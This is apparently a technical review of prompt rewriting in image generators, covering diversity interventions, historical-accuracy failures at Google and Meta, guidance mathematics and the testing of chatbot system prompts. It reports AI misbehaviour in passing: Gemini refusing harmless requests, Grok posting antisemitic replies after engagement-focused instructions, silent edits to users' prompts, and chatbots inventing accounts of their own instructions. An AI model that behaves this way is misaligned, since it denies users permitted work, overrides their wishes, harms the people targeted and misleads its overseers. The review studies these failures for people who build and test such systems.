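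| Qwen-Image-PE, 9 billion parameters | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Overall benchmark score | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion parameters | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Overall benchmark score | 54.4 | 62.2 |

The larger gains on prompts that need inference suggest that the language model contributes reasoning as well as wording. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tests this by switching the rewriter in Alibaba's interface on and off while keeping the image model, prompt and random seed the same. The task was to fill in an answer box in a picture, which could require arithmetic or factual knowledge. With the rewriter off, the image-editing models left the box empty every time, so accuracy was 0%. With it on, the best system reached 91.7%.

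Rewriting helps partly because it brings prompts closer to the captions the image model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues compared word frequencies in rewritten prompts and training captions, using a divergence that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. The divergence was 0.229 for prompts from Qwen-3.8-Max, a general language model not trained specifically for the task, and 0.105 for prompts from the largest trained rewriter. The trained rewriter's prompts also produced better images, which scored 62.2 on a benchmark compared with 59.6 for Qwen-3.8-Max. But Qwen-3.8-Max had already improved the score by 5.2 points over the original requests, twice the additional gain from the trained rewriter. The trained rewriter also improved the scores of four other image models by 3.9 to 8.0 points, without access to their training captions. Useful detail therefore seems to help even when the wording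 does not closely match the captions.

A poor rewriter can be worse than none. When Zhang and colleagues trained rewriters on captions with little information, the score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 or even 44.7. A rewriter with only 2 billion parameters scored 49.6 even though it was trained on detailed captions. These results contradict *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another image model, which says that its approach to rewriting "can only help and never hurt". Good rewriters also slow image generation. In experiments by Abdulrahman and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model made each picture take 1.64 times as long. An 8-billion-parameter model reduced this to 1.11 times but kept only two-thirds of the gain on prompts needing inference.

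Google's current image models appear in this literature only as complete products. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Nano Banana 2.0 scored 59.8 and Nano Banana Pro scored 59.5, but it is not possible to tell from these scores how much rewriting contributed to either result.

### Three ways to decide when to add words

The developer of a diversity intervention has to choose how the system recognises the requests that need it. The system can add a fixed phrase to every request, add words when a rule applies, or let a language model decide from the context.

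| Design | "A portrait of a doctor" | "A portrait of a male doctor" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Adds the phrase | Adds the phrase | Also affects requests that need no change |
| Rule | Adds words because no listed term for sex appears | Leaves the prompt alone because of "male" | Misses anything that the rule's author did not foresee |
| Language model | Adds words if the context leaves sex open | Should leave the prompt alone | Slower, and its decisions are harder to predict |

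A fixed phrase may not work on the requests that need it. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested image generators that use a language model, with its own system prompt, to read the user's prompt. The test prompts named only an occupation. They scored bias from 0 (equal shares of every group) to 1, averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

| Method | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA1.5 |
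|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| The same fairness instruction for every request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Language model rewrites the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Language model writes a new system prompt for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly more biased. Writing a system prompt for each request worked best, but the pictures were still far from balanced. It took 5% more computing on Qwen-Image and 23% more on SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt achieved little, perhaps because the language model made changes such as "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". This names no sex or ethnicity, so the image model still fills them in from its defaults. The words added to DALL·E 2 prompts named a particular race and gender, a method Park and colleagues did not test.

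Extra detail can also strengthen stereotypes. In the same study, bias rose as prompts became longer and more specific, even though the bias score excluded any attribute specified in the prompt. A request for a female civil engineer often produced an image of a white woman with blonde hair.

A language model that rewrites prompts can behave much like a fixed rule. Baum and Villasenor found that DALL·E 3's rewriter, a language model, changed "a group of rich people" to a "diverse group" of elegantly dressed people, but added nothing similar for "rich people". The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the change. Even with "diverse" added to the prompt, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity.

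Language models can also add people where none belong. An early version of DALL·E 3's rewriter inserted a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles into a scene of "tiny potato kings" in a palace made of potatoes. A similar misreading can put the wrong people into a historical scene. Even a correctly placed word can affect other parts of the image, as with the violinist beside the "Asian" guitarist. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly man reading in a park, the blurred background changed as well.

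### How many requests to rewrite

Suppose that an image model draws women in 21% of pictures when the request leaves sex open, and in 98% when the prompt asks for a woman. If the rewriter adds "woman" to a random fraction r of these requests, the share of women becomes

0.98r + 0.21(1 − r).

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives r = (0.5 − 0.21) / (0.98 − 0.21) ≈ 0.38, so rewriting about 38% of the requests gives an even split. In general, r = (t − u) / (i − u), where t is the target share, u is the share without the instruction, and i is the share with it.

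The calculation assumes that the system recognises which requests leave the person's sex unspecified. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 requests leave it unspecified, the other 200 ask for a man, and an added "woman" overrides the user's words 98% of the time.

| Requests for a man that the detector wrongly treats as open | Of these, rewritten | Pictures with the wrong sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
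| 20 (10%) | about 8 | about 7 |
| 200 (no working detector) | about 75 | about 74 |

Seven wrong pictures are less than 1% of the total, so reliably detecting these errors requires the separate test set of requests that already specify the detail. A product that generates a million such pictures a day would get more than 7,000 of them wrong in this way.

The opposite mistake, failing to recognise open requests, makes rewriting less effective. If the detector finds only 80% of open requests, rewriting 38% of those it finds gives 44% women. The developer can compensate by rewriting 47%, but the higher rate also applies to the 20 wrongly flagged requests and raises the number of wrong pictures from about seven to about nine. If the detector finds fewer than 38% of open requests, even rewriting all of those it finds is not enough.

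A single rate also fails when the model's starting proportions differ by occupation. Suppose it draws women in 5% of its pictures of engineers and 87% of its pictures of nurses. Adding "woman" to 38% of the requests would raise those shares to 40% and 91%. An even split would require adding "woman" to 48% of the requests for engineers and "man" to some of the requests for nurses.

DALL·E 2's method avoids this problem because it specifies a sex in every open request. If the rewriter adds "woman" to half of them and "man" to the other half, and the image model follows both instructions 98% of the time, then 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 50% of the images show women for every occupation. The developer does not need to know the original percentage for each occupation, but mistakes in detection do more harm. A request for a man that is wrongly flagged as open now has a 49% chance of producing a woman,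 up from 37%.

### Hidden edits

Users objected to changes they had not agreed to. In a thread titled *DALLE* on OpenAI's community forum, one complained that people cannot get an exact result if the system alters their carefully chosen words without consent, and asked OpenAI to improve the training data instead. Another partly defended the practice as an attempt at "no default ethnicity", since the prompt "beautiful women" had previously produced white women, but still expected most people to value consent over representation. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model has inherited.

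An experiment supports the complaint about precision. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible in at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best fifth. Each person used DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. None of them knew that their prompts might be rewritten, which OpenAI's programming interface did silently by default at the time. DALL·E 3 produced closer copies than DALL·E 2, but rewriting reduced this improvement by 58%. The true loss may be larger, because the hidden instruction did not prevent all rewriting.

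This result is compatible with the gains on DrawBench. A user who types a short request leaves most of the picture unspecified, and GPT-4 can add sensible details. The participants were trying to match a particular picture that GPT-4 could not see, so any detail it added was a guess. Jahani and colleagues also found that about half of DALL·E 3's advantage came from people adapting their prompts to the new model. Hidden rewriting may make it harder to adapt by obscuring which words caused which change.

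OpenAI concedes that automatic rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and conflict with what a user wants. It argues that an underspecified prompt needs some default, and that the people DALL·E 3 depicted by default were disproportionately white, female and young. That is a good reason to choose the default deliberately, but it does not justify hiding the choice, and it does not apply to prompts that already specify these traits.

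Some newer systems address these two points. The rewriting instructions in *Lens* (2026), a report on an efficiently trained image model, require the language model to leave a sufficiently detailed prompt unchanged or make only minimal edits. *Boogu-Image-0.1* describes its rewriter as a translator of the user's intent rather than an enhancer of content. OpenAI's interface now returns the revised prompt so that developers can inspect it, and Alibaba's switch lets them turn rewriting off. Turning it off makes the images worse when the image model depends on its rewriter, as the empty answer boxes in *Pixel is All You Need* show.

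## When instructed images contradict the facts or the request

An image generator can follow an instruction that should not have applied and draw something false, such as a racially mixed group of founding fathers. It can also ignore a request for an unusual picture and draw the usual one. Both failures involve combinations that are rare or absent in the training data. Fixing one can worsen the other, because the more closely a model follows every word, the more a wrong word added by a prompt rewriter distorts the image.

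### Gemini's historical figures

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. The Washington Post (2024) describes a viral post that appeared to show Gemini's response to a request for a portrait of a founding father of America. The four pictures showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial dress. The same account also posted pictures of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as a pope. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) also mentions multiracial Nazis and medieval British kings. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and, in a statement reprinted by Fortune (2024), promised an improved version soon.

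Some of the pictures were less wrong than critics assumed. The Washington Post points out that several likely candidates for the next pope were Black cardinals from Africa, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. No one outside Google knows how often the errors occurred. Shortly before the shutdown, a Post reporter tried six requests that didn't specify race, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a handsome man, and got images of white people each time. Google meant to vary the results of requests like these. Six requests are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the intervention missed some of the cases it was meant for, as well as acting where it should not have.

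Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the day after the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people, but a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Google's tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had over time become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. A test set of requests whose outputs must not change would have exposed the tuning fault before release. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

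### The evidence for a hidden rewrite

"Tuning" could mean a training change or an edit to written instructions. OpenAI, for example, tuned a system prompt for DALL·E 3. Raghavan's post does not mention prompt rewriting, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions, so the evidence that a rewriter was used comes from outside Google and varies in quality.

Gemini's design made it possible to add words to a user's request before generating an image. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that the chatbot interpreted each request and passed its own version to a separate image model, Imagen 2. Ars Technica wrote that the system "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" during this step. It cited a user who said he had persuaded Gemini to describe the process, which is weak support, since a chatbot can invent an account of its own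 instructions. Other users reported that the unfinished-sign trick, which had exposed the words added to DALL·E 2 prompts, also worked on Gemini, producing a medieval English king holding a sign that read "black african". If the report is accurate, it is the strongest evidence of the three, because those words are unlikely to have come from anywhere but the prompt.

Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a later page about other products, describes a language model that adds detail to prompts by default for certain versions of Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. Its stated purpose is to improve picture quality, and the page is not evidence of what Gemini did in early 2024.

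Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, offered the Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, perhaps at random. Or it might have generated more pictures than it displayed, say ten for every four, and moved those with darker-skinned people to the front. The second method can only choose among pictures that the image model already draws. Suppose Imagen 2 made one founding father in ten non-white without being instructed to. A batch of ten would contain the four needed for the viral post 1.3% of the time. If the rate were one in fifty, that would happen about three times in 100,000. People share unusual results, so even a 1.3% chance doesn't rule the explanation out, but reordering alone would have produced few such sets. A training change could also have caused the errors. Hidden rewriting of prompts is the most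 likely explanation, though Google's account leaves the cause uncertain.

### The same fault at Meta

Meta had a similar problem. A week after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (1 March 2024) reported that Meta's Imagine tool was still drawing diverse founding fathers and Black popes. A request for a group of people in American colonial times produced a group of Asian women, and a request for "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms.

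The last two results may be a side effect of adding one description to a whole prompt. If a rewriter adds "Asian women" to a request for a group, the people in the picture may all change together. This is a guess, because Axios did not see Imagine's internal prompts, but Ars Technica had noticed what looked like inserted diversity terms when it tested the tool in December 2023. Meta also blocked some words, including "Nazi", "slave" and the singular "pope". A blocklist prevents particular embarrassments but leaves the faulty rule in place, as the request for a group of popes showed.

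### DoFaiR: measuring the loss of accuracy

News reports show that misplaced instructions can make generated images historically false, but not how much a given instruction reduces accuracy. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using a benchmark called DoFaiR. It has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a type of participant, and lists which groups took part and which group was the largest.

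The team had GPT-4o propose events from different periods and cultures, searched Wikipedia for evidence about the participants, and had GPT-4o label each case from the retrieved passages. Two people checked 130 of the labels and judged about 93% correct. For each case, the team asked the image model for the faces of representative participants. FairFace, the automatic detector, sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

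Four metrics compare the picture with the historical record. The table's example assumes that all the real participants were white and that the picture shows mostly white people, with some Black and East Asian people.

| Metric | What it measures | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant demographic accuracy | Share of the seven groups correctly shown as the largest or not the largest | 7/7 = 100% |
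| Involved demographic accuracy | Share of the seven groups correctly shown as present or absent | 5/7 ≈ 71% |
| Involved demographic F1 | A combination of two F1 scores, one for present groups and one for absent groups | 50% for present groups, 80% for absent groups |
| Factual diversity divergence | Number of groups in the picture minus the number in reality, divided by seven | (3 − 1)/7 ≈ 29% |

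An F1 score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). The white participants count as one hit and the two extra groups as two false alarms, so the F1 score for the present groups is 2/4.

A picture showing only Black people would get every face wrong, but its involved demographic accuracy would also be 71% because five of the seven groups would be correctly absent. Its divergence would be zero because the picture and the record each have one group. An accuracy of 65% therefore does not mean that 65% of the pictures are right, and a divergence near zero does not prove that any of them are.

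Wan and colleagues tested two instructions from earlier research on bias. One asks for people "from diverse racial groups". The other adds the condition that anyone can hold the role, whatever their skin colour or race. Both have gender versions. The results for DALL·E 3 on race follow.

| Prompt | Largest group, accuracy | Groups involved, accuracy | Groups involved, F1 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
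| No added phrase | 77.38% | 64.90% | 60.03% | 18.98% |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 51.94% | 28.44% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 78.18% | 68.55% | 62.85% | 14.95% |
| "Anyone can hold the role" | 72.15% | 56.39% | 51.62% | 31.01% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 81.06% | 69.46% | 63.30% | 14.40% |

With seven groups, these percentages mean that the average picture got about 2.5 groups wrong without an added phrase and about 3 wrong with either phrase. The average number of surplus groups in a picture rose from 1.3 to 2.0 with one phrase and 2.2 with the other. Across both phrases, diversity increased in 54.7% of the race cases and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, so about 35% of all race cases became both more diverse and less accurate.

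Even the pictures made without an added phrase involved some intervention, because OpenAI's API rewrote DALL·E 3 prompts by default at the time and the rewriter had its own diversity instructions. FairFace's mistakes also inflate the count, since one misread face in a crowd adds a group. Both problems affect every row, so they change the starting level more than the comparison between rows.

The gender results are less reliable. One row for DALL·E 3 matches a row for Stable Diffusion in all four figures, which looks like a copying error. An error there would affect the average 181.66% rise in divergence that Wan and colleagues report. That figure is the mean of four increases for DALL·E 3, two on race and two on gender, and the largest comes from the doubtful row. On race alone, the average rise is about 57%.

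### Putting the facts into the prompt

The rows with retrieved facts come from a remedy that Wan and colleagues call fact-augmented intervention. The system first searches Wikipedia for documents about the participants, and a language model uses them to write an instruction stating who took part. The image model then receives this instruction along with the diversity phrase, so that the historical facts limit how the phrase is applied. A simpler version skips the search and has the language model supply facts from its training.

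Retrieval raised accuracy on the groups involved to 68.55% with one phrase and 69.46% with the other, both higher than with no diversity phrase. Using the language model's own knowledge gave 66.09% and 60.89%. Wan and colleagues also tried telling the language model to think step by step, which gave 64.81% and 62.92%. They explain the weakness of this approach with cases in which the model correctly identified that only men had taken part, then produced a plan to alter that fact to satisfy the instruction.

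The test favours retrieval because the system searched Wikipedia with the same procedure that had produced the correct answers, so it drew on much the same evidence as the answer key. A product would get requests that its search covers less well. The method also needs an image model that can use long prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 failed to produce meaningful pictures from them, so the team tried the method only on DALL·E 3. Even in the best result, the average picture was wrong about two groups out of seven.

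Newer generators seem to handle famous cases better, judging by the rise from 92% to 97% in OpenAI's ahistorical test, but less famous facts are harder. For example, a request for a patient with prostate cancer largely implies the patient's sex without stating it. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, a 2025 study, twelve people rated 9,060 pictures of 29 diseases from four generators. Adobe Firefly and Meta's Imagine produced pictures of both women and men with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy.

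A misplaced diversity instruction could produce that pattern, although the study attributes most of the errors to the training data. The same four generators also drew too many white patients across the diseases as a whole, so they left out variety that the facts support while adding variety that the facts exclude. A rule that checks for words such as "male" or "woman" cannot prevent these errors, because preventing them requires medical knowledge.

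### Requests that lose to the usual picture

A model's defaults can override a user's plain request even when no instruction is wrong. Federico Bianchi and colleagues published early examples in 2023, in which Stable Diffusion kept a stereotype that the prompt explicitly contradicted.

In the best-known case, from the same year, Arsenii Alenichev of the University of Oxford and two colleagues wanted to reverse the familiar charity photograph of a white doctor and suffering African children. They asked Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors caring for white children. The Institute of Tropical Medicine's *Perpetuating Prejudice* reports that in over 300 attempts the patients always had dark skin. The Ethox Centre at Oxford displays one result that shows a white doctor with Black children, although the prompt was for a Black doctor and white children.

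Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that Midjourney had no trouble drawing Black African doctors or white suffering children when the team requested either alone, but failed when the team requested them together. In 22 of over 350 pictures, the doctors were white too. Requests for traditional African healers helping white children produced 152 images, of which 25 showed white men in beads and African prints and only one showed a Black healer with a white child.

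Alenichev told the broadcaster that he had not designed a rigorous study, and the prompts varied. But if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, so the failure was more than bad luck. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, got around a similar problem without retraining the model. When he asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway, it produced people in tattered clothes. He then gave it about 40 pictures along with the words, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, some of which he had retouched, and Midjourney produced what he wanted.

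Meta's Imagine made this error too, adding unrequested ethnicities to images of colonial America. In *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, CNN's Catherine Thorbecke reports that it also could not reliably draw couples or friends of different races when users asked for them.

### How often current models refuse the unusual

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, measured the imbalance by writing three prompts for each scene. The first leaves a detail open, the second specifies the stereotype, and the third specifies its opposite. For example, the first prompt might describe "a mover helping with relocation", and the third would change "a mover" to "a woman mover". They started from 4,705 stereotypes in two existing collections and kept the 1,831 for which the image model Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype by default. They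 generated three pictures for each prompt with Qwen-Image and used a second model to classify which attribute each picture showed.

When the prompt left the detail open, 52% of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. Explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 72.0% of the time, and requests for the opposite succeeded 48.1% of the time. Some of these failures are unrelated to bias, because attributes such as nationality are hard to draw or recognise. Grouping the scenes by how strong the default was gives a fairer comparison.

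| Open-prompt pictures showing the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two of three | 80.9% | about 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | about 54% |

In the scenes with the strongest default, 31% of the pictures showed the stereotype even though the prompt asked for the opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man every time Dai and colleagues asked for a woman mover.

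The researchers chose the scenes for Qwen-Image's biases, so these rates do not describe ordinary requests. Other models show the imbalance too. When the researchers sorted the scenes by the defaults of Stable Diffusion 3, its gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero to 58.6 points. They gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 only the open prompts, and both leaned towards the stereotype about as strongly as the older models did. GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score of the four while matching the wording of 99.6% of its prompts, so a model can follow a prompt closely and still default to stereotypes for details the prompt leaves out. How these two commercial models treat explicit counter-stereotypical requests remains an open question.

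The problem extends beyond people. In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), images for the prompts "a yawning orange" and "a shrimp made of steel" drift back towards an ordinary orange and an ordinary shrimp. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on whole scenes that break the laws of nature. Its 1,092 scenarios come in three versions: one that follows the real law, one that changes the law and describes the visible result, and one that changes the law and leaves the model to infer the result.

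Every model scored lower when the law changed, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, though the best commercial models held up well. The open model SANA 1.5 fell from 0.82 on the real law to 0.35 on the changed law with the result described, and 0.23 without the description. The scoring exaggerates the drop a little, because a model that does badly on the real version of a scenario gets zero for the altered versions, however good those pictures are.

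Lei and colleagues also found that replacing an object's common name with a description improved the results. This is likely because a familiar noun implies the object's usual appearance, while a description leaves more open. A prompt rewriter can therefore help by describing the parts of an unusual object instead of relying on its name.

### Requests to leave something out

Negation causes a related failure. A prompt for "a desk without a lamp" mentions a lamp, and image models often draw one. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares 759,869 pairs of prompts, one negated and one positive, using 916,272 pictures. In 8% to 19% of cases, depending on the model, the unwanted thing appeared just as it did when the prompt asked for it. In another 9% to 25%, the model only partly suppressed it. Open models scored below 0.038 on the benchmark's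 measure of sensitivity to negation. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09, on a much smaller sample of 4,290 pictures.

Most of the remaining cases do not count as successes. The models drew the thing too faintly for the scoring system to label even when the prompt asked for it, so nobody can tell whether the negation worked. *NegT2IBench* (2026) warns that automatic judges also make errors, sometimes reporting objects that are not in the picture. Prompts with a negation are usually longer, and long prompts are harder to follow, so the benchmark uses its 4,800 prompts to compare ones that have the same number of objects and statements and differ only in how many statements are negative.

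"Do not show" is a poor instruction to pass to an image model, so a developer can have a language model first turn it into a positive description, such as a desk with nothing on it but a book. The rewriter that turned "a cherry tree in winter" into a tree with bare branches also described an absence without using the word "no".

### Guidance and the odds of a rare picture

One piece of mathematics covers both misplaced instructions and ignored requests. Many diffusion models strengthen the effect of a prompt through guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. In an idealised form, the probability of a picture y given a request r is then proportional to

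p(y) · p(r | y)^w,

where p(y) is how common the picture is without any request, p(r | y) is how well the request fits it, and w is the strength of the guidance. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary conditional probability.

Suppose that the model must choose between a rare picture and a common one. The odds of the rare picture are

prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times better the request fits the rare picture than the common one. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the results are as follows.

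| Likelihood ratio | Odds at w = 1 | Odds at w = 2 | Odds at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | about 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a likelihood ratio of 100, doubling w raises the chance of the rare picture from about 9% to about 91%. With a ratio of 1, guidance has no effect because there is no difference to amplify. Negation probably belongs near the bottom of the table. If a model extracts little more than "desk" and "lamp" from "a desk without a lamp", a picture with a lamp fits the request about as well as one without.

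Misplaced instructions can do more harm when a model follows prompts closely. When a rewriter adds an ethnic term to a request for the founding fathers, the term becomes part of r. An explicit term fits the unhistorical picture far better than the historical one, so it can overcome even a very strong default. A model that ignored the term would have drawn the right picture. The DoFaiR results fit this account: the diversity phrases lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy on the racial groups involved by about 8 points, but lowered that of the older Stable Diffusion 2.0, which follows prompts less closely, by only 3 to 5. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

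Real generators do not follow the formula exactly. The program uses w to exaggerate predictions about noisy, half-finished pictures at every step, and this does not in general produce the distribution that the formula gives for finished pictures. The model also estimates both probabilities from its training data, and its estimates are worst for combinations missing from that data. Strong guidance reduces variety and can oversaturate or distort the picture, which limits how much guidance a developer can use. Generators that build a picture token by token need not use guidance.

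The right-hand column of the table shows how large the discrepancy can be. Wan and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion with w at its usual setting of 7.5. At that setting, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 would give a one-in-a-thousand picture an even chance, and a ratio of 100 would make it practically certain. Yet models of this kind still return the stereotype when the prompt plainly asks for something else. Either the prompt changes the models' predictions much less than a reader would expect, or the formula describes the models badly.

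*IMPLICIT-Bench* found that Qwen-Image's success rate on counter-stereotypical requests stayed near 53% whether the default was moderate or strong. If the likelihood ratio were similar in every scene, the rate should fall as the default grows stronger. It may have stayed flat because it averages scenes where the added word almost always works and scenes, like the woman mover, where it almost never does. Stronger guidance would help little in the latter scenes, because it can only multiply an effect the word already has.

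## Writing system prompts for a text model

Developers steer a chatbot mainly through its system prompt. An edit takes minutes and reaches every user of the product at once, so a careless sentence can do a lot of damage.

### Drafting an instruction

Suppose a chatbot praises weak business plans. A developer might start with "Be honest, direct and engaging, and keep your answers short." This sentence asks for four behaviours, so if the answers become rude, the developer can't tell which word caused it. A better instruction covers one behaviour and states when it applies:

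"When users ask for an opinion on their own work, start with its most serious problem. If it has no serious problem, say so. If they ask only for its strengths, give only those."

The last two sentences protect the user with a correct proof and the user who wants only a list of strengths.

Examples help when a standard is hard to define, such as how blunt criticism should be. The model may also copy an example's length or subject, so several examples that vary in both are safer than one.

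Wording also affects how well a model follows a system prompt, sometimes for no obvious reason. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of the same formatting rules on a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The model followed 63.8% of the rules when they were written as a list and 56.8% when they were written as ordinary sentences.

Following one instruction can make it impossible to follow another. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes a prompt with eight instructions, one of which required JSON, a data format for computer programs. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so, without warning, broke four other instructions, including those for an "Assumptions" heading and a closing summary line. When two instructions can conflict, the developer should state which one takes priority.

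### Testing and releasing a prompt

A regression test checks that a change has not brought back an old fault or created a new one. The developer keeps every request that once caused trouble, adds requests whose answers should stay the same, and runs them all after each edit. A program can check features such as length or valid JSON, but a human or a language model has to judge tone. Each request needs several runs because answers vary. A fault that appears in 20% of answers still has a 4% chance of being absent from 14 answers in a row.

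A second person should review the edit before release. A version history records each change with its date, author and reason, so the team can restore the previous text if something goes wrong. It should also record which model the prompt ran on, because the same words can have a different effect on a different model. Releasing the edit to a small share of users first limits the damage from faults the tests missed.

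### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly when users tag it in posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began mentioning the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites questions about the name of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's pay and a wrestling match.

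xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to prevent employees from editing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

xAI did not identify the person or quote the added text. Outside evidence supports its general explanation but cannot confirm the details. CNBC reproduced the replies, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who also suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the fastest way to change a bot's output. The replies stopped within hours, which fits a prompt edit better than retraining. Grok itself gave a researcher what it presented as the text of the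 edit, but chatbots often invent such details.

The second incident was worse. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company named three lines as responsible:

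- Grok should tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies above its "core values" and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread.

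The timing is consistent with outside reports. Sixteen hours after the update was about 6 p.m. Eastern time, which is when Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). But Czopek also points to a different edit, made over the preceding holiday weekend, in which xAI changed Grok's public prompt so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not include that line among the three it blamed, and did not explain in its account whether the line contributed.

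The two incidents exposed different weaknesses in the release process. In May an employee could bypass review. In July the harmful text arrived through a code update, so reviewing only the prompt file might not have caught it. Tests therefore need to run on the complete text that the software assembles and sends to the model.

### How far the prompt was the cause

If xAI's ablations were sound, the three lines explain why Grok changed on 8 July. They do not fully explain the content of its posts, because none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. That material had to come from Grok's training or from the posts it was answering. Experts told Czopek that both the instructions and the training probably played a part, and one noted that Grok's training data included X posts, many of them full of misinformation.

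Putting the same lines into another company's model would help separate the effect of the lines from the effect of the model. Suppose the lines raised the rate of hateful replies from 0% to 5% in Grok but left it at 0% in the other model. That would suggest the lines caused the change in Grok, but only in combination with something about Grok itself. xAI's account does not include this comparison or any figures from its ablations.

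Even so, the incident shows how an instruction meant for tone can override other values. Reflecting a post's tone is harmless when the post is a joke about football, but when the post is racist, a racist reply follows the instruction. The instruction needed a limit, such as "Match the length and formality of the post, but do not adopt its opinions or insults." Developers should test style instructions on hostile and extremist posts as well as ordinary ones.

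### Finding the responsible line

A developer can look for the cause of a fault by removing lines from the prompt:

1. Collect requests that produce the fault, and keep the model and its settings fixed.
2. Run each request many times with the full prompt and record how often the fault appears.
3. Remove one line, run the requests again, and put the line back. Repeat this for every line.
4. Add each suspect line on its own to a prompt that does not produce the fault.
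5. Test the suspects on new requests, and run the regression tests to see what else their removal changes.

Step 4 is necessary because removing one line at a time can give misleading results when lines interact. Suppose a fault appears in 30% of answers with the full prompt, and only lines A and B could cause it.

| Lines in the prompt | Fault rate if either line is enough | Fault rate if both are needed |
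|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 30% |
| A only | 30% | 0% |
| B only | 30% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

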